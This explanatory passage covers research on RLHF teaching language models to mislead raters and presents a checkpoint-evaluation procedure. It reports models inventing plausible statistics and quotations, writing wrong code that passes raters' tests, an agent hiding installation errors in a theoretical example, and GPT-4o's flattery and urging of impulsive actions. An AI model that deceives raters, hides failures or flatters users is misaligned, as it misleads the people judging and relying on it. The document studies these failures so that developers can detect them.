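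Raters then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and no rater saw the same question twice. For the reading questions, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per item. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers had dropped candidates who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model, and they paid raters more for correct judgements. The gold labels for the programs came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

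| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little | Little | Little |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

A rater who guessed would be wrong half the time. On the reading questions, raters did only somewhat better than guessing before the model was trained, and worse than guessing after it was trained with the task-specific reward. That reward came from people who judged without a time limit, so untimed labelling did not prevent the decline.

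Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This rules out harder questions as the reason the trained model's mistakes were harder to spot.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. Raters also put in no less effort on those outputs. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming tasks, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

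The researchers also trained models directly on the gold answers and full sets of tests, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval changed little or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong outputs more persuasive.

### Why raters accepted more wrong outputs

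On the reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model made up plausible statistics and quotations. One rater cited the invented statistics as a reason to agree with an answer about scientific publishing. The trained model also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who checked the passage.

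Before training, the model often argued for one answer and then the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the logical mistakes in them were subtler. Raters who relied on obvious contradictions therefore had fewer signs of error to look for.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the starting model's usually failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read because they had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's. Raters quickly found the fault in the starting model's clearly organised program, but they missed the faults in the trained model's tangled program because it passed every test they tried.

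Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector could identify wrong answers from a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Such a detector can't yet replace expert judgements of the outputs.

### Limits and a challenge to the result

These models were small, and a larger one might have learned to produce correct outputs more easily. The time limits also made the reading task very hard, so more time could have reduced the errors before and after training. The result for programs depends heavily on the simulated reward. A program that passed the two simplest tests got full marks, so training did not reward passing the harder ones. A reward model trained on many raters' verdicts might have penalised some failures on the harder tests.

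In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the more serious objection that major bugs in the experiments' code may explain much of the result. They say the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without doing the task well. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims.

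Chandna and colleagues mainly criticise how Wen and colleagues trained the models. They do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. If their criticism is right, Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how much harm ordinary RLHF does. The figures still show that raters can be much worse at judging one model's wrong outputs than another's, and that approval alone doesn't reveal the difference.

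*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers partial support from a different experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. However, the experiment didn't repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison of raters' verdicts with gold labels.

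### When raters see only part of the work

The raters in that study could read the whole output, but when an AI agent installs software or searches the web, the rater may see only a short log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a model learns from RLHF in that situation.

In this theory, a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run seems better on average under that belief. The reward model learns the rater's estimates of how good each run is, and training on that reward produces the policy that looks best to the rater.

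In one of their examples, an agent installing software can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time and the possible results have the following values.

| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 10 | A success message | 10 |
| It failed and the agent showed the error | −5 | An error message | −5 |
| It failed and the agent hid the error | −7 | Nothing | −0.7 |

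The hidden failure is worse than the visible one because the user doesn't know what to repair. When the rater sees nothing, they think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, which is worth −7, and a 90% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. Their estimate is therefore 0.10 × (−7), or −0.7.

An agent that shows errors has a true average value of 2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. An agent that hides errors has a true average value of 1.5, but the rater estimates it at 4.65. Training would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. Showing errors would look better to the rater only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 71% likely (5 divided by 7).

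Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes the rater overestimate it. They also describe an opposite fault, overjustification, in which the policy performs worse to prove that it did the work. For example, if a rater tends to take silence for laziness, the policy may print a long log that users don't want.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. Under this assumption, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best but doesn't look best. The reasoning also applies to DPO.

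In small simulations, the researchers gave the training method an exact description of what the rater could see and believe. The method then found the best policy in three of the four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. Developers rarely know raters' beliefs so precisely. When the task is installing software, it is simpler to show raters the complete log or have a program check whether the software runs.

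### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of harm from approval signals in a widely used product involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

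The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says such clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the clicks.

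OpenAI's checks relied heavily on approval. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the new version based on the users' positive signals, despite the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

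In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This points mainly to users favouring answers they liked in the moment. A user can recognise flattery and still enjoy it, so a fact-checker or a longer time limit wouldn't necessarily change their rating.

In some cases, users probably approved of replies partly because they couldn't judge them. A user who asks whether to act on a sudden decision may not know enough to recognise bad advice, and nobody can tell from one pleasant reply how months of such replies will affect them. If those users would have withdrawn their approval after seeing the consequences, their clicks were errors by their own standards. OpenAI's posts don't show how many clicks were of this kind, so the case is stronger evidence that optimising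 for approval is dangerous than that raters lack knowledge.

### Checking a trained model

A planner can look for these problems by comparing ordinary raters' verdicts with expert ones during training:

1. Before training, set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will learn from. Include some of the kinds that mislead raters, such as the painkiller question.
2. Have the starting model and several checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training) answer them. Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Checkpoints at equal intervals are therefore spaced about evenly along d, the measure in their curves.
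3. Have experts judge each answer without a time limit. If the questions have fixed answers, as the reading questions did, the same gold labels work for every checkpoint. Otherwise the experts have to judge each new set of outputs.
4. Have ordinary raters judge the same answers with their usual time and tools. They shouldn't know which version wrote an answer or see the same prompt twice.
5. Record approval and correctness separately, and compare the false positive rates on prompts that both versions got wrong.
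6. Apply a stopping rule chosen before training began.

Approval and error rates also show which mistakes increased. Raters make two kinds of mistake: they accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Counting each as a share of all outputs gives

approval − correctness = wrong outputs accepted − right outputs rejected

error rate = wrong outputs accepted + right outputs rejected

The share of wrong outputs accepted is half the sum of the two lines. The share of right outputs rejected is half the difference, the second line minus the first. The next table applies these formulas to the changes that Wen and colleagues measured, assuming that correctness did not change.

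| Change per 100 outputs | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' errors | +7.4 | +15.6 | +14.4 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | +8.4 | +10.8 | +14.4 |
| Right outputs rejected | −1.0 | +4.8 | 0 |

For programs, nearly all the new errors were wrong outputs that raters accepted. The task-specific reward raised approval least, yet it led raters to accept more wrong answers than the general reward did. Raters also rejected more right answers with the task-specific reward, which kept the rise in approval small. A developer who looked only at approval would have worried less about the task-specific reward than about the general one.

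#### A stopping rule

A planner might stop training and return to the last acceptable checkpoint if any of these happens:

- Correctness falls.
- Approval rises at least five points more than correctness.
- The false positive rate rises by at least ten points.

The thresholds are judgement calls, and a medical service should probably set stricter ones than a tool for writing slogans. All three of Wen and colleagues' runs would fail the third condition, with false positive rates rising by 23.5, 24.1 and 18.3 points. They would also fail the second if correctness did not change. However, the task-specific run would have passed the second if correctness had risen by just over one point, so the false positive rate gives a clearer warning.

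The check needs enough wrong outputs to be reliable. In each comparison, Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions that both versions got wrong. With one verdict on each, the 95% range for the rise is about 10 to 37 points for the general reward and about 5 to 32 for programs. Both rises are probably real, but the rise for programs could be smaller than the ten-point threshold. A margin of ten points either way requires about 200 shared errors, and a margin of five requires nearly 800.

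If a model is wrong on a fifth of prompts, finding 200 shared errors requires at least 1,000 prompts. At $18.50 each, expert verdicts on two versions' answers would cost about $37,000. Using questions with known answers would save money, as would including more prompts that the starting model gets wrong. With the second approach, results must be weighted by how common such prompts are in normal use, or the overall approval and correctness figures will be misleading. Wen and colleagues had to reweight their results for a similar reason.

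When a planner compares many checkpoints, the one that looks best may do so partly by chance. The planner should keep some prompts unused until the end and test the chosen checkpoint on those.

If the policy fails the check, the wrong outputs that raters accepted are the most useful ones to send to experts. The experts' labels can go into the next round of reward-model training, along with a description of what misled the raters.

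Checking answers for correctness isn't enough to catch sycophancy like GPT-4o's, since a flattering answer may contain no false statement. For advice and emotional support, the planner can ask users for a second rating days later and have experts read whole conversations. The planner can also test for sycophancy directly, using prompts in which the user is plainly wrong or about to do something rash. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.
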